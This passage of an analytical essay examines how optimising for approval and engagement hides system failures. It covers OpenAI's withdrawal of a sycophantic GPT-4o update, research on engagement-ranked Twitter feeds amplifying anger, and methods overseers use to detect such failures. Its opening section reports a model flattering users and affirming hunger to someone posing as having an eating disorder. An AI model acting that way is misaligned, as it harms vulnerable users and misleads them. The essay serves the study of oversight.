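OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Users had complained in the meantime. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and received them. The blogger Willison (2025)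 wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This episode supports part of the fourth premise and counts against the rest. Users' approval hid the fault from the company's tests, as the experiments on flattery would suggest, but the fault did not stay hidden for long. Because the change was sudden, people could compare the new replies with those they remembered from the week before and post the worst ones publicly. OpenAI had also kept the old version and could restore it.

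A gradual change would have been harder to notice. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Suppose each of five updates made a model agree with users' mistakes 4 percentage points more often, and testers noticed only increases of 10 points or more. Testers who compared each version only with the previous one would miss the entire 20-point increase, but those who compared each version with the original would notice the problem at the third update, when the increase reached 12 points.

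OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let its testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics looked good. Those testers were useful partly because they judged the model by the company's written principles rather than by whether they enjoyed its answers.

### What people click and what they say they want

If years of using a recommender had brought people's standards into line with its measure, they should say they want what it shows them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 806 regular Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post.

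Participants rated the engagement-ranked posts very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. The political posts selected by the ranking were much angrier than the recent ones, and the posts it selected made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking, so the ranking did well on the company's usual measure even though users rated its political posts lower.

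Other research agrees. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that, in a study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to get into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values their feeds should favour, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed would put first.

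These people had not come to share the ranking's standard, at least about politics, which counts against the fourth premise. Anyone who asked them could have found evidence that engagement is a poor measure. Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom learn what users say they want, so most keep ranking by engagement. A company that earns more when people stay longer may fail to correct the measure more from lack of interest than from lack of evidence.

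What people say they want is also an imperfect standard. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the posts that person had most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

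### Ways to find a hidden failure

A company can look for hidden effects with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users whom the system is kept from influencing. Since the holdout otherwise differs from other users only by chance, a lasting difference between the two groups is good evidence of what the system does. The company has to compare the groups on something other than the measure it doubts, or it will count longer visits as proof of success. The experiment described by Northwestern (2026) did this for two months. It compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users, and asked participants weekly about their experience and their feelings towards the other party. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without spoiling people's enjoyment.

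Holdouts miss effects that reach everybody. Suppose writers learn that anger attracts attention, and the average anger of all posts rises from 10 to 18. The ranking then favors the angriest posts, so ordinary users see an average of 20. People in the holdout see 18, and the company concludes that its system adds 2 points, although the full effect is 10. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect on hostility between parties after up to three months. Withholding a system from whole towns or countries would capture more of the effect. But there are few countries to compare, they differ in many other ways, and people in one country read posts from another.

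A record made before the system's release can reveal a change even if the system has affected everyone. But the record has to predate the system's influence. Milli and colleagues used recent posts from accounts that people followed as their baseline, but the ranking had probably already influenced whom those people followed. A baseline also doesn't reveal the cause of a change. The Swedish foresters had an excellent record of spruce growth, but they could not use it to separate the effect of replanting from that of nitrogen in the air. And a record contains only what somebody thought to write down, which in the German forests was timber.

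Overseers can also check a system against an outcome that it can improve only by doing its job, not by winning people over, as Sen checked reported health against life expectancy. For a medical model, that outcome might be patient survival. Some of these outcomes take decades to observe. Training on one also rewards the system for finding ways around it, so developers would do better to keep at least one check out of both training and their decisions about which version to release.

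Rival systems help if they fail in different ways. Results from a hospital that still treated everyone would have shown van Amsterdam's hypothetical hospital that patients with fast-growing tumours could live longer. But rivals often pursue the same measure. Milli and colleagues report that both Twitter and TikTok ranked posts by predicted engagement, so comparing their feeds would provide little evidence about whether engagement was worth pursuing. In the lending example, a hundred competitors settled on almost the same harmful forecast. The first system may also have formed the tastes people use to choose between rivals.

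People who are free to refuse can report failures that no one planned to measure, as ChatGPT's users did, but their refusals are useful only if somebody records them. The app that lost 30 unhappy users looked better as a result, but its developers would have learned more by asking why they left. Refusals can also mislead. Brazilians rose against the civil register partly because of a false rumour, and comparing people who give up a product with those who keep it is not a fair test, because the two groups differ. Job applicants who all face the same screening model can hardly refuse it, and someone who has come to like what a system does to her, as Alice did with her assistant, has no reason to refuse.

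All these methods work badly for a slow change across a whole population. If an AI system altered what nearly everyone wanted over thirty years, there would be no unaffected group for comparison, and old records couldn't show the cause because too much else would have changed. Few people would complain about a change too gradual to notice. The spread of "delve" was easy to trace because it happened within two years and researchers had earlier recordings, but a thirty-year drift in vocabulary would look much like ordinary language change.

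Releasing a system in some places years before others would leave some groups untouched for a time, though comparing the groups would miss any effect that took longer to appear than the delay. Overseers could also keep old ratings, transcripts and versions of the system, and regularly ask new judges to score the same material. Foresters have begun to set up long-term plots to find out what planting does to the soil. They have to choose what to measure on those plots decades before anyone knows which measurements will matter.
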